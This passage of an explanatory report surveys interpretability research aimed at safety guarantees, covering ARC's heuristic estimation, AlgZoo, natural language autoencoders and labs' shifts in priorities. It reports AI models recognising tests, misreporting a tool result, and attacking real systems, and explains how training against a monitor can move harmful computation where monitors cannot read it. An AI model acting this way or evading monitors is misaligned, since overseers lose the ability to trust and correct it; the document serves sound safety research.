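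Quadratic logit decomposition, the method closest to ARC's ideas, thus did worse than its competitor in trained networks, whereas cumulant propagation did better than its competitor in random ones. But the two methods differ, because quadratic logit decomposition takes its activations from sample runs and does not model how earlier layers produced them. Importance sampling works only if the search can find inputs that lead to the rare output, so a cryptographic trigger would defeat it.

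### Can an estimate be accurate enough?

An estimator can satisfy the matching sampling principle without giving useful estimates of rare events. An event with a small probability p has a variance of about p, so the principle allows a squared error of ε²p. Always answering 0 has a squared error of p², which is smaller whenever p is below ε². An estimator given the computation of a million runs could therefore meet the standard for a one-in-a-billion failure by always answering 0. ARC hopes that a mechanistic estimator that matches sampling on every network will do far better than sampling on networks with structure. In experiments by Wu and colleagues on wide random networks, estimates were useful at probabilities well below those that sampling could estimate, but only down to about two in a hundred million.

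David Matolcsi similarly objects in *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda* (2025) that the probability of a catastrophe may be much smaller than the error in the estimate. If an explanation leaves even 0.1% of a network's behaviour unaccounted for, a failure rate of one in a billion is a million times smaller than the unexplained part.

One reply is that errors in such estimates often multiply instead of adding. In the example with three independent conditions, an error of 10% in each probability changes the product by at most about a third, even though the product is 10⁻¹⁸. Similarly, if a failure occurs when a Gaussian quantity is at least five standard deviations above its mean, overestimating the mean by a tenth of a standard deviation raises the estimated failure rate from about 2.9 to 4.8 in ten million. That is still accurate enough to tell a rare failure from a common one.

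The reply works only if the analysis has correctly identified how the failure happens. Suppose a separate branch of the network, like the one that switches on in 2032, pushes the same quantity up by ten standard deviations on one input in a billion. This shifts the quantity's mean by only 10⁻⁸ standard deviations, and even the fourth cumulant changes by only about 10⁻⁵. Estimates of the network's typical behaviour would have to be extraordinarily precise to reveal the branch, so the estimator would need advice describing it.

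## From random weights to trained weights

Cumulant propagation works on wide random networks because the relations it leaves out are mostly weak, and their effects have random signs, so they tend to cancel. Training can undo this because gradient descent strengthens whatever lowers the loss, which may be a relation among many neurons at once.

Suppose six of the 1,000 neurons in a layer always output 1 or −1. Any five of them are independent, but the sixth is always the product of the other five. Every cumulant that involves at most five of them is then the same as if all six were independent. If the later layers compute the product of all six, a method that tracks cumulants up to fifth order estimates an average output of 0, although the product is always 1. In a random network, no group of six neurons is likely to matter much more than the others, but training can let a single group decide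 the output if its product helps to predict the right answer.

Tracking every group isn't practical, because 1,000 neurons contain about 1.4 quadrillion groups of six. But stating which group matters takes only about 50 bits, and an estimator can receive this kind of information as advice.

### The matching sampling principle with advice

ARC extends the matching sampling principle to trained networks by giving the estimator, G, some advice, π. Each architecture should have one estimator, and every possible setting of the weights θ should have advice that makes the estimator at least as accurate as random sampling in about the same time. The advice doesn't have to make sense to a human, but it may be at most a constant times as long as the list of weights.

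Under these rules, the advice could simply contain the network's average output, and G could copy it. ARC therefore splits the network's input into a context c and a random remainder x. G has to estimate the average over x for a randomly chosen c:

E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² × E_c[Var_x(M_θ(c, x))]

The right side is the expected squared error of sampling with 1/ε² runs per context. For a chess program, c might be a position and x the random numbers that determine how the rest of the game goes, so G estimates the chance of winning from that position. A 100-bit context has about 10³⁰ possible values, too many for advice of the permitted length to list an answer for each, so useful advice has to describe how the network works.

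The bound is an average over contexts, so G may be badly wrong in a few. Paul Christiano, who returned to ARC as executive director in August 2026, expects that a specially chosen question may need extra advice, about as many bits as it takes to specify the question.

ARC does not require G to check that the advice is true. Suppose a training algorithm generates thousands of random networks and keeps the one whose average output is furthest from what its structure suggests. Someone who watched the selection would know that the network is an outlier, but might have no short proof of it. If the advice had to be checkable, ARC would multiply G's allowed time by the number of weights. Without the check, the estimate is only as trustworthy as the procedure that produced the advice.

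### Explaining a network while it trains

Good advice is of little use if nobody can find it. ARC's "train and explain" version of the principle pairs each training algorithm T with an explaining algorithm E. Both receive the same random seed s, which fixes the starting weights and the random choice of training examples. T produces the weights and E produces the advice, and E may take at most a constant times as long as T. The error bound now averages over seeds as well as contexts:

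E_{c,s}[(G(T(s), E(s), c, ε) − E_x[M_{T(s)}(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² × E_{c,s}[Var_x(M_{T(s)}(c, x))]

Because E can follow every step of training, it can record structure as gradient descent creates it. If E takes exactly as long as T, the computation needed to produce the network doubles. ARC calls this an alignment tax (the extra resources needed to make an AI system safe) of 100%, and considers it a small sacrifice to avoid a catastrophe.

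However, the average over seeds brings back the weakness of theorems about training methods, since the network in use could be an exception.

The conjecture is also very general. One special case is that a single estimator can handle any computer program with a time limit, given suitable advice. ARC shows that such an estimator would also solve the problem for every neural network architecture.

### Networks with one trained layer

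ARC's first serious attempt to handle trained weights uses a network with one very wide hidden layer. The hidden layer keeps its random weights, and gradient descent trains only the second layer, which combines the hidden neurons into one output. ARC does not expect cumulant propagation to work here, because for some second-layer weights the largest cumulants are of high order, and the method would drop them.

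Instead, ARC approximates the output, before its final activation function, by a polynomial f in the inputs. It then calculates the cumulants of f from the polynomial's coefficients. For one standard Gaussian input and f(x) = ax + b(x² − 1), the results are

mean = 0, variance = a² + 2b², third cumulant = 6a²b + 8b³

If a = 1 and b = 0.5, the variance is 1.5 and the third cumulant is 4. We can calculate both without running the network. With more inputs, the coefficients form large tables. For 100 inputs, the degree-3 table has a million entries. Each cumulant is then an infinite sum of products of such tables.

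ARC puts the tables into the advice. If the hidden layer is wide enough, the advice is allowed to be long enough to hold all the tables the estimate needs, and ARC believes that an explaining algorithm can learn them while gradient descent trains the second layer. Adding up the infinite sum is harder. Brute force is fast enough if the hidden layer is vastly wider than the input. For hidden layers that are wide but not that wide, ARC had only part of a solution in 2025, and its list of posts in November 2026 did not include a complete one. Wu and colleagues still described trained multilayer perceptrons as a key challenge in May 2026.

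Even a complete solution would cover a narrow case, since developers normally train every layer. Random recurrent networks may be an intermediate step. They apply the same weights repeatedly, so ARC expects interesting structure to arise in them by chance far more often than in random multilayer perceptrons.

### Structure as compression

There is no general language for writing advice yet. According to Winer, ARC's best guess is that advice should describe structure as a way of compressing the weights.

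The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros have a very short program, while a million coin flips almost certainly need one about a million bits long. But the coin flips contain no structure to explain, and a second measure, sophistication, reflects this. It is roughly the length of the shortest program that describes a set in which the string is a typical member. For the coin flips, that set is all strings of a million bits, which a short program can describe.

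The same idea might work for weights. Suppose half of a network's neurons are noisy copies of the other half. An estimator that treats the weights as independent would give wrong estimates for this network. Advice could describe the family of all networks with this kind of copying. This network is a typical member of that family, so an estimator that works well on average over the family should work for it too. Winer describes the strategy as an attempt to turn worst-case problems into average-case ones.

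A short description may be too slow to use. Winer's example is AlphaZero, a network that learned board games without any training data. The rules of the games, the training algorithm and a random seed describe its weights completely, but an estimator that started from this description would have to repeat the training run. The compressed descriptions by Qiu and colleagues have the same drawback, because rebuilding the student means training it again. Winer suggests that advice might instead be a series of programs, each longer than the one before but faster to run.

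These ideas are at an early stage. Winer admits ARC doesn't fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type, and would regard continued failure as a huge red flag.

### AlgZoo

ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of small networks for testing such ideas. ARC trained the networks, which have between 8 and 1,408 weights, on simple algorithmic tasks. The family it has studied longest finds the position of the second-largest number in a list. For the list 3, 9, 5, the answer is the third position.

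These networks are recurrent. They read one number x at a time and update a list h of neuron values:

new h = ReLU(W × old h + w × x)

After the last number, another set of weights turns h into a score for each position. ARC judges an explanation by whether it yields a mechanistic estimate of the network's accuracy on random Gaussian inputs.

| Neurons | List length | Weights | Accuracy | How far ARC has explained it |
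|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | Errs about once in 13,000 lists | Fully, with an almost exact estimate |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | 98.5% | More or less fully, with an estimate that roughly matches sampling |
| 16 | 10 | 432 | 95.3% | Partly, with no estimate that matches sampling |

The smallest network resembles one that ARC built by hand. After the handmade network reads the first number, x₀, its two neurons hold ReLU(x₀) and ReLU(−x₀). After it reads the second, x₁, they hold ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and ReLU(x₀ − x₁). The score for the first position is the first neuron's value minus the second's, which equals x₁ − x₀, and the score for the second position is x₀ − x₁. For the list 3, 5, the scores are 2 and −2, so the network correctly picks the first position.

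The trained network does nearly the same thing. For some combinations of inputs, it multiplies x₀ and x₁ by factors that differ by about one part in 2,048, so it can give the wrong answer when the two numbers are almost equal. This happens for about 1/(2π × 2,048) of inputs, or 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the measured error rate. Sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to estimate the accuracy this precisely, while ARC's calculation takes a few operations.

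The explanation has a total surprise of about 40 bits. Checking the signs and sizes of the weights accounts for 14 bits, comparing pairs of factors for 4, and noting two near-equalities for 22. ARC thinks this total plausibly equals the amount of optimisation that training put into the network. ARC's standard for a full understanding is that the two are equal.

This analysis checks every region of inputs in which the network is a linear function. The number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the list. ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks for the network with 32 weights, but that is not enough for the one with 432 weights.

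ARC therefore looked for features in the larger network and found them in five of its 16 neurons. One holds the largest number before the latest one, and another holds the amount by which the latest number raised the maximum. The other three compare the latest number with a maximum, which in two cases leaves out one earlier number. By extending this pattern, ARC built a network with 22 neurons that is right 99% of the time. But most of the remaining 11 neurons have many strong connections, and ARC could not match them to neurons in the handmade network. The handmade network therefore shows one way to do the task, but doesn't explain why the trained network is right 95.3% of the time.

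This recurrent network has far fewer weights than the network that finds the largest of four numbers. But it uses the same 16 neurons ten times, so any approximation made at one step affects the next, whereas the larger network uses its attention head only once.

ARC has challenged other researchers to estimate the 432-weight network's accuracy as efficiently as sampling does, and would consider success a major breakthrough. A single estimate could be right by luck, so ARC proposes adding noise to the weights and averaging the estimation method's squared error over many noisy copies of the network. Readers who tried the challenge found more patterns in the activations, but largely by running the network, and ARC wants them to deduce the correlations from the weights.

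In the comments on *Returning to ARC*, one reader claims to have calculated the accuracy exactly from the weights and reports that the result matches the sampled accuracy to six decimal places, but the code is private. Sampling takes tens of billions of runs to reach that precision, so the calculation may have used the same samples. In the same discussion, Christiano wrote that explaining the AlgZoo networks would be a huge milestone for ARC.

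### The no-coincidence principle

ARC's belief that the 432-weight network has an explanation comes from a more general belief about mathematics. Timothy Gowers proposed that whenever something in mathematics looks like an outrageous coincidence, there is a reason for it. For example, if 11% of the digits of pi were 3s, mathematicians would expect to find out why. A trained network's low loss is similar, because random weights would almost never achieve it.

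ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (Neyman, 2025) turns the principle into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, which never send two different inputs to the same output. Each circuit maps 3n bits to 3n bits. The coincidence, called P, is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros.

For n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit behaves like a random permutation, each of them has a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros. The expected number of such outputs is therefore about 1,024, and the chance of getting none is about e⁻¹⁰²⁴, or 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. Some circuits have P for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns the final zeros into ones.

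The conjecture is that there is a fast program V, which receives a circuit and some advice, with two properties:

- For every circuit that has P, some reasonably short advice makes V accept.
- For 99% of random circuits, no advice makes V accept.

("Fast" and "reasonably short" mean that the running time and the length grow at most polynomially with the size of the circuit.)

Neyman first considered ordinary circuits that output 1 on every input. But V could test for this by running the circuit on a few random inputs. Many deep random circuits also give the same output on every input, so the coincidence isn't surprising. With reversible circuits and large n, a random test has almost no chance of finding an input that violates P.

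V can accept a circuit that doesn't have P. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the rest with no visible pattern. It has P with probability about 37%. V has to accept every such circuit that has P, and without a further pattern to distinguish them, it will also accept many that don't. If the second condition applied to all circuits without P instead of 99% of random circuits, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists reject. V checks heuristic arguments, and it is weaker than a proof checker because it can accept circuits without P.

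Under the principle, a coincidence needs an explanation only if it is too unlikely for the number of equally simple coincidences that could have occurred. Hilton points out that 10 bits can specify about 1,000 possibilities, so if each happens 1% of the time, about ten of them should happen by chance.

### A version for neural networks

Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, look for random neural networks that could take the place of reversible circuits. The networks' outputs on different inputs have to be nearly independent, as if the network were a random function. With suitably scaled weights, a wide layer with activation function σ changes the correlation k between two inputs to

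E[σ(y)σ(z)] / E[σ(z)²]

where y and z are standard Gaussians with correlation k. For ReLU, a correlation of 0.5 becomes 0.61 after one such step and 0.68 after two, so a deep network responds to different inputs in nearly the same way. If we subtract 0.399 from ReLU, which makes its average over a standard Gaussian zero, the correlation falls to 0.43 and then 0.36. Using an approximation for wide networks, Dunbar and Aaronson prove that the correlation dies out with depth exactly when the activation function is nonlinear and has an average of zero. The tanh function qualifies.

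Their conjecture concerns random tanh networks with n inputs, each either 1 or −1, and n outputs. The coincidence is that no input makes all the outputs negative. Taken literally, this is too common. There are 2ⁿ inputs, and each makes all the outputs negative with probability 1/2ⁿ, so if the network behaves like a random function, the coincidence occurs about 37% of the time. V would have to accept all of these networks while accepting at most 1% of random networks, which is impossible. Counting only half of the outputs would fix this, because a random network should then have about 2^(n/2) inputs that make all the counted outputs negative.

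Neural networks also resemble random functions less closely than reversible circuits do. For circuits of practical size, the remaining dependence between outputs is exponentially small. Dunbar and Aaronson prove only a weaker result for neural networks and say that networks may need exponentially wide layers to match the circuits. They take no position on whether their conjecture is true.

No one appears to have proved or refuted either the circuit conjecture or a repaired version of it for neural networks. The closest result is in *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025), which shows that, with an extra assumption, a slightly weakened form of the circuit conjecture implies much stronger versions. One commenter replied that they saw no clear reason to believe the assumption.

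ARC suspects that the circuit conjecture is true but cannot be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, since a proof would have to rule out that some circuit has P by pure luck. Researchers could still find a specific V that seems to work. A refutation might lead ARC to change direction. Dunbar and Aaronson add that a refutation would be evidence that circuits nobody can make sense of are common, and that AI models probably contain some.

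### What finished weights can hide

Even if every surprising behaviour has an explanation, it may be impossible to find in the finished weights. Winer notes that most cryptographers believe indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. This is a way to disguise a program without changing what it does. If two programs of equal length behave identically and one is disguised, no efficient method can tell which one it was, so any structure that only one of them has is hidden from an efficient analyst. The same limit applies to neural networks, because a network is also a program.

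A disguised network still has a short explanation: the original network and the steps that disguised it. Someone who watched the process could have written this explanation down, even though no one can efficiently find it from the disguised network alone. This is why ARC wants to monitor training. Whenever the model learns something, such as a fact about chemistry or a rule of thumb for playing Go, the explaining algorithm would add it to the advice.

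The limit concerns the worst case, and there is no obvious reason why gradient descent would produce networks whose structure is obscured. Researchers have recovered useful structure from small trained networks, including the one that finds the largest of four numbers. But Wu and colleagues think that estimating a trained network's output will probably require access to its training, even if nobody tried to hide how the network works.

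If they are right, people who download trained weights without a training record could not get this kind of guarantee. Even a record would be incomplete if training started from weights that someone else had disguised.

### Matolcsi's doubts

David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left very sceptical of its agenda. Matolcsi finds the no-coincidence principle dubious but at least somewhat plausible. Mathematicians have used heuristic arguments for a very long time without creating a formal language for them, and Matolcsi thinks creating one would be a revolution in mathematics.

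A more practical question is how an explaining algorithm should divide its limited computing time. A chess network might rely on the rule that a queen is worth nine pawns without containing any explanation of why it works. An algorithm that tried to derive the rule could use more computation than training did, and run out of time before reaching the parts of the network that matter for safety. Matolcsi knew of no good way to direct the search for explanations.

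Christiano replied in 2026 that ARC no longer plans to choose what to explain. The advice should cover all the structure that training put into the weights, and the estimator should work out the remaining details by using more computation. For the chess network, the estimator should be able to calculate how much losing a queen reduces the chance of winning, more accurately than playing out many games would. Christiano concedes that the agenda now looks much more ambitious, but thinks it is easier to test. Facts a network absorbs from real-world data remain a separate problem.

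### Christiano's two bets

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano describes ARC's plan as two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. People who simulate billiard balls or test a search algorithm on random problems are often surprised by the results, but in essentially every case somebody has eventually understood them. Christiano thinks neural networks are very likely the same in principle, only far more complex.

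The second bet is that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour. Mathematicians have discovered thousands of phenomena by hand and reliably explained them by hand. Gradient descent now finds much more complicated behaviour, and ARC hopes it can find the explanations too. Christiano puts the chance of this at less than 50%. The history of mathematics is limited evidence because some explanations took decades. Matolcsi's worry about computing time also applies directly. Because of obfuscation, the bet can also fail for anyone who has only the finished weights.

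The second bet depends most on how the compute needed for explaining grows. Suppose training takes C operations and explaining takes C^1.5. Explaining would then take 1,000 times as many operations as training for C = 10⁶, but 10¹³ times as many for C = 10²⁶. A method that works on small networks could therefore be useless for large ones. Christiano writes that ARC is prepared to give up on any method that doesn't scale as well as training.

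In Christiano's personal judgement, ARC has about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. Those goals are to find explanations of models trained on real-world data, to do so automatically and efficiently, and to use the explanations to answer questions that sampling cannot. Christiano also estimates that ARC's work over the next few years will reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of percent, for example from 20% to 19.6%. Matolcsi recalls that ARC researchers usually gave the ambitious plans a 10–20% chance, but personally puts it much lower.

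If the plan is going to fail, Christiano sees a significant probability that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months of August 2026. The AlgZoo networks are a natural place to look for failure because their tasks and input distributions are exactly defined, so ARC could not attribute a failure there to the complexity of real-world data.

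## What interpretability would have to deliver

All three routes from a network's weights to a guarantee need a description of what the network computes, but each needs a different kind.

| Route | What interpretability would supply | What happens if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Regret bound | An algorithm with a known regret bound, and a proven limit on how far the network's choices can differ from the algorithm's | The limit is too large to help, or nobody can prove one |
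| Compact proof | A division of the network into an explained part and a remainder, with a proven limit on how much the remainder can change the output | The guaranteed performance is too low |
| Heuristic argument | A list of the relations between quantities that noticeably change the estimate | The estimate is wrong, possibly without any sign of it |

Mistakes in interpretation do the least harm in a compact proof, where they can only weaken the guarantee. A heuristic estimator given an incomplete list of relations still returns a number, and a reader can't tell from the number that any are missing. Errors can also go unnoticed in the regret route if someone measures the network's deviation on sample histories instead of proving a limit on it.

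An analyst can also have trouble telling which relations belong on the list. Suppose a network does something harmful whenever the sum of 1,000 terms exceeds 150, where each term has mean 0 and variance 1 and the sum is Gaussian. If the terms are independent, the sum has a standard deviation of 31.6 and exceeds 150 on about one input in a million. If every pair of terms has a correlation of 0.01, the standard deviation is 105 and the sum exceeds 150 on 7.6% of inputs. An analyst who checked the pairs one at a time could reasonably dismiss every correlation as too weak to matter.

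### Why covering 99% may not be enough

Researchers often score an explanation by the share of activation variance it explains. They rebuild the activations from the explanation, measure the squared error, and compare it with the squared error from always guessing the average activation. A perfect explanation scores 100%, and one that does no better than guessing the average scores 0%.

If activations typically lie 100 units from their average and an explanation accounts for 99% of their variance, the explanation is still typically off by 10 units, a tenth of that distance. This is because variance measures squared distance. The unexplained 1% is 1% of 10,000, which is 100, and its square root is 10.

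Suppose the network chooses between two answers by taking a weighted sum of these activations, where the weights form a vector of length 1 and a positive sum gives the right answer. If the explained part contributes 5 to the sum, a remainder of length 10 pointing directly opposite to the weight vector changes the sum to −5, and the network gives the wrong answer. The remainder's length alone rules this out only if it is below 5, which corresponds to a score above 99.75%.

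A remainder that pointed in a random direction would hardly matter. With 10,000 activations, a random remainder of length 10 typically shifts the sum by only 0.1. The same gap between the worst case and the typical case made the compact proofs much weaker. A heuristic argument may use the smaller figure, but only if nothing in the network aligns the remainder with the readout direction. Training may well align them if that lowers the loss.

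The score is also an average over inputs, so an explanation that is perfect on 99% of inputs and misses all 100 units on the rest scores 99% too. A feature that moves the activations by 100 units on one input in a million accounts for a millionth of the variance, so an explanation can leave it out and still score 99.9999%. The branch that switches on in 2032 in Hilton's example could be such a feature.

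### What counts as reliable

An interpretation that supports a guarantee has to include every part of the network that can change the behaviour in question, however rarely. Ablation can miss such parts even on common inputs. If two attention heads supply the same information, disabling only one changes nothing, so a researcher who tests them separately will conclude that neither matters.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi discuss a criterion that could help to detect omissions. They call an explanation hard to vary if no small edit improves the following score:

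log(probability of the data given the explanation) − complexity of the explanation

When both terms are measured in bits, this is the negative of ARC's total surprise. But an explanation can pass this test and still be badly incomplete, because adding a missing circuit may require a large edit.

The error also has to be known, and measured in a form that the guarantee can use. For a regret bound, it has to be measured as error in the probability of choosing each action, and for a proof, as error in the differences between output scores. An average error is enough to estimate average accuracy, but the comparison with Hedge showed that it is not enough for a regret bound against an adversary.

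The error may be larger on unusual inputs, where rare failures are likely to occur, than on ordinary text. Ayonrinde and Jaburi include a property they call fruitfulness, the probability an explanation assigns to data its makers had not seen. They allow this data to come from a different distribution, chosen to try to refute the explanation, which is a much harder test than setting aside some of the original data.

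Small errors add up when an explanation has many parts. Suppose a behaviour depends on 50 components in sequence, and the account of each component is right on 99% of inputs. If the mistakes are independent, the whole account is right on about 60% of inputs. If they might not be independent, we can guarantee only 50%, because the mistakes might all fall on different inputs. A proof about a large network therefore needs either very small errors in each part or a reason why the errors cancel.

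Finally, a program has to be able to calculate with the interpretation. The description "this neuron responds to Colorado" is informative to a reader, but it does not determine the neuron's activation on a sentence about Denver. A language model could estimate the activation from the description, but the guarantee would then also depend on the language model's accuracy.

### Features, neurons and graphs

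The best-known tool of recent years is the sparse autoencoder, which works like a crosscoder but at only one point in a model. Its features are easier to name than raw activations, but nothing ensures that the list is complete. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe the gaps in its coverage as unpredictable.

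*God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes how enthusiasm for these feature lists faded in 2024 and 2025. Different teams that analysed the same model got different lists. A feature that seemed to mean "God" might also activate on vaguely awe-inspiring text, or on text with no logical connection to religion. For practical tasks such as lie detection, the features generally did no better than simpler methods. They may still be useful for exploration, but a proof requires an exact description of when a feature is active.

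Some researchers have gone back to studying individual neurons. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an openly available language model, for the interpretability company Goodfire. On each run, they set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero, which raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. An explanation of average performance could therefore concentrate on strong activations, though not necessarily on a fixed set of neurons, because different neurons may be strong on the next input. Average loss, like explained variance, is a poor guide to rare inputs on which the weak activations might decide the output.

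Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents write a short description of what each neuron does. A second model that read the description could distinguish passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. But predicting when a rarely firing neuron will fire requires a much lower error rate. Suppose a neuron fires in one passage in 1,000, and the second model misses 5% of those passages and wrongly flags 5% of the others. Out of a million passages, it will correctly flag 950 and wrongly flag 49,950, so only about 2% of its flags will be right.

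In a more demanding test, Tigges and colleagues disabled a neuron and filled in its strong activations with values predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair. The agents also wrote text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens, so the largest activation in a very large sample is not a safe upper limit. One neuron that usually responds to Colorado also has a rare second mode for tornadoes, the kind of exception a short description might leave out.

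Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, draws a more optimistic conclusion from related work at Goodfire. Almost no neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image network, seemed interpretable. In a version with an improved architecture but the same size and training data, 99–100% of that layer's neurons were easy to interpret. Cammarata now thinks that researchers can understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of weights, but calls this a working hypothesis. *The Beauty of Something Grown* cautiously welcomes the idea, and quotes Chris Olah's earlier remark that much of what is inside networks may be "effectively unobservable dark matter". Even if Cammarata is right, understanding each neuron would not solve the 50-component problem, because a guarantee depends on how the neurons work together.

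An attribution graph traces which features influenced a single output and estimates how strongly. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) used circuit tracing to study Claude 3.5 Haiku in a variety of contexts.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a graph to investigate why Claude Opus 4.6 misreported a tool's result. They gave the model an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. In the graph, an "ends in 91" feature, active before the tool call, influenced the final answer more than the "ends in 92" feature from the tool's result. This plausibly explains one answer, but a guarantee about arithmetic would have to show when the same kind of conflict occurs on other problems and which feature determines the answer.

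### Turning activations into text

In 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced the natural language autoencoder, which describes activations in ordinary English. It consists of two copies of the model under study. One copy turns a list of activations into a short text, and the other tries to rebuild the activations from that text alone. Reinforcement learning rewards texts that allow a close reconstruction. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* explains that nobody can check a description directly, because nobody knows what an activation encodes, so the quality of the reconstruction serves as a substitute.

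The finished tools explain 60–80% of activation variance. By the same arithmetic as before, the remainder is between √0.2 and √0.4 of the typical size, or 45 to 63 units out of 100. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports a score of 70% for a version trained on a Qwen model, which leaves 55 units. If only their size is known, these remainders could overturn a margin of 5, since they are at least nine times as large.

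Descriptions with higher reconstruction scores are also not always more useful. Among three Claude models, the tool for Opus 4.6 had the lowest reconstruction scores but did best on four of five tests that checked whether its descriptions contained information the activations should hold. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues caution that differences between the models make this comparison hard to interpret.

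To test whether the descriptions identify causes of the model's output, the researchers looked at the model halfway through writing a rhyming couplet. The description suggested that the model would end the next line with "rabbit". They changed the description to refer to a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations. The model then switched to rhymes such as "mouse" or "house" about half the time. The description had therefore captured something that affects the output, but with the intervention working only half the time, it is far from a complete account of how the model chooses a rhyme.

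The descriptions also contain false statements, at a rate Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call substantial. Given a text about Korean historical records, the tool named a chronicle that the text never mentions. Broad themes are more reliable than details, and a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. The second copy of the model is only a weak check. Deleting a true claim usually harms the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the pattern is noisy.

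These error rates all concern claims about the input, which anyone can compare with the text. Claims about what the model is thinking matter most for safety, but they can't be checked this way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could only test them indirectly. For example, descriptions of Opus 4.6's activations mentioned being evaluated more often in test transcripts than in real use, and less often when the researchers made the tests more realistic. This held even in transcripts where the model wrote almost nothing about being tested.

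Their measure counts a transcript as showing awareness if the description of any of 50 randomly chosen tokens mentions it. This rule is good at catching brief signs of awareness, but false alarms accumulate. If each description had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the rule would wrongly flag 39% of transcripts. That may be acceptable for comparing two groups of transcripts, but it would be a poor basis for a claim about any single one.

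### Two laboratories change course

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced on 3 December that Anthropic's interpretability team now concentrates on work that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. For years, the team's main aim had been to understand models fully by splitting them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Lindsey says a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while turning activations into text is proving tractable.

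Developers also need such tools more urgently than before. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic has investigated several cases in which its models attacked real systems, and these investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" at the time. Monitors based on the new tools already run in production, but Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

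Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a move from ambitious reverse engineering to problems that bear directly on AI safety, with progress measured on tasks that researchers can test today. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda named Anthropic's work on test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an influence. That work showed that recognising tests explained part of the model's good behaviour, without needing a full account of the model.

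Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, told Wiblin in July 2025 that he sees no realistic way to understand models well enough for the "robust guarantees that some people want from interpretability" (*Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*). According to the interview's summary, picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should still help, provided that other techniques fill in the gaps.

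How much a partial tool helps depends on which concepts it misses. If each use of a concept has an independent 19% chance of going unnoticed (1 − 0.9 × 0.9), a plan that uses a concept ten times will almost certainly be noticed at least once. But if the tool can never detect a tenth of the concepts, a plan built only from those concepts will always go unnoticed, and a second monitor that misses the same concepts would not help. Partial tools therefore protect much better against harmful behaviour that arises by accident than against behaviour that has adapted to them.

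Training can produce that adaptation. If developers reward a network for not setting off a monitor, gradient descent favours any change that achieves this, including moving the harmful computation into the part of the activations that the monitor cannot read. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano treats interpretability strong enough to train against as a separate, more ambitious project that is quite similar to ARC's. He also warns that even with better detection, developers may have no good response to the problems they find.

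*The pragmatic interpretability trap* raises a different objection. Interpretability tools take more effort than reading a model's outputs, so if researchers judge both by results on practical tasks, they will keep whichever tools improve those results, whether or not the tools produce any understanding. The paper argues that natural language autoencoders provide neither practical usefulness nor understanding, because nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a description and the description may be invented. The point about tracing is correct, but the verdict on usefulness seems too harsh. In a test by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, AI agents with these descriptions did better than those without them at finding out why a deliberately misaligned model behaved as it did.

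### Whether people need to understand the explanation

Most interpretability research aims for explanations that people can follow. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that a good explanation should improve its listener's understanding, but they cite several studies in which plausible explanations were incomplete or did not match the model's internals at all. Readers find such explanations convincing, so readability can make errors harder to notice.

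The Alignment Research Center does not require its advice to be readable, because it expects neural networks to contain structures too complicated for anyone to understand fully. It seeks what it calls a full, algorithmic understanding, whereas almost everyone else in the field seeks a partial, human understanding.

An explanation of a large network could be too long for anyone to read in full. Suppose a network has a trillion weights and its explanation needs one bit per weight, about what Qiu and colleagues needed to describe an efficiently trained language model. Written as ordinary text with eight bits per character, the explanation would have about 20 billion words. Someone reading 250 words a minute without a break would need around 160 years to finish it. People could read a selection, but they would then depend on whoever chose it.

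An advantage of readable explanations over ARC's approach is that a person reading them may notice a problem that nobody thought to ask about. ARC's estimators address only questions that someone has stated formally. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. Descriptions of the activations suggested that the model treated the user as a native speaker of that language well before it began to answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the answer.

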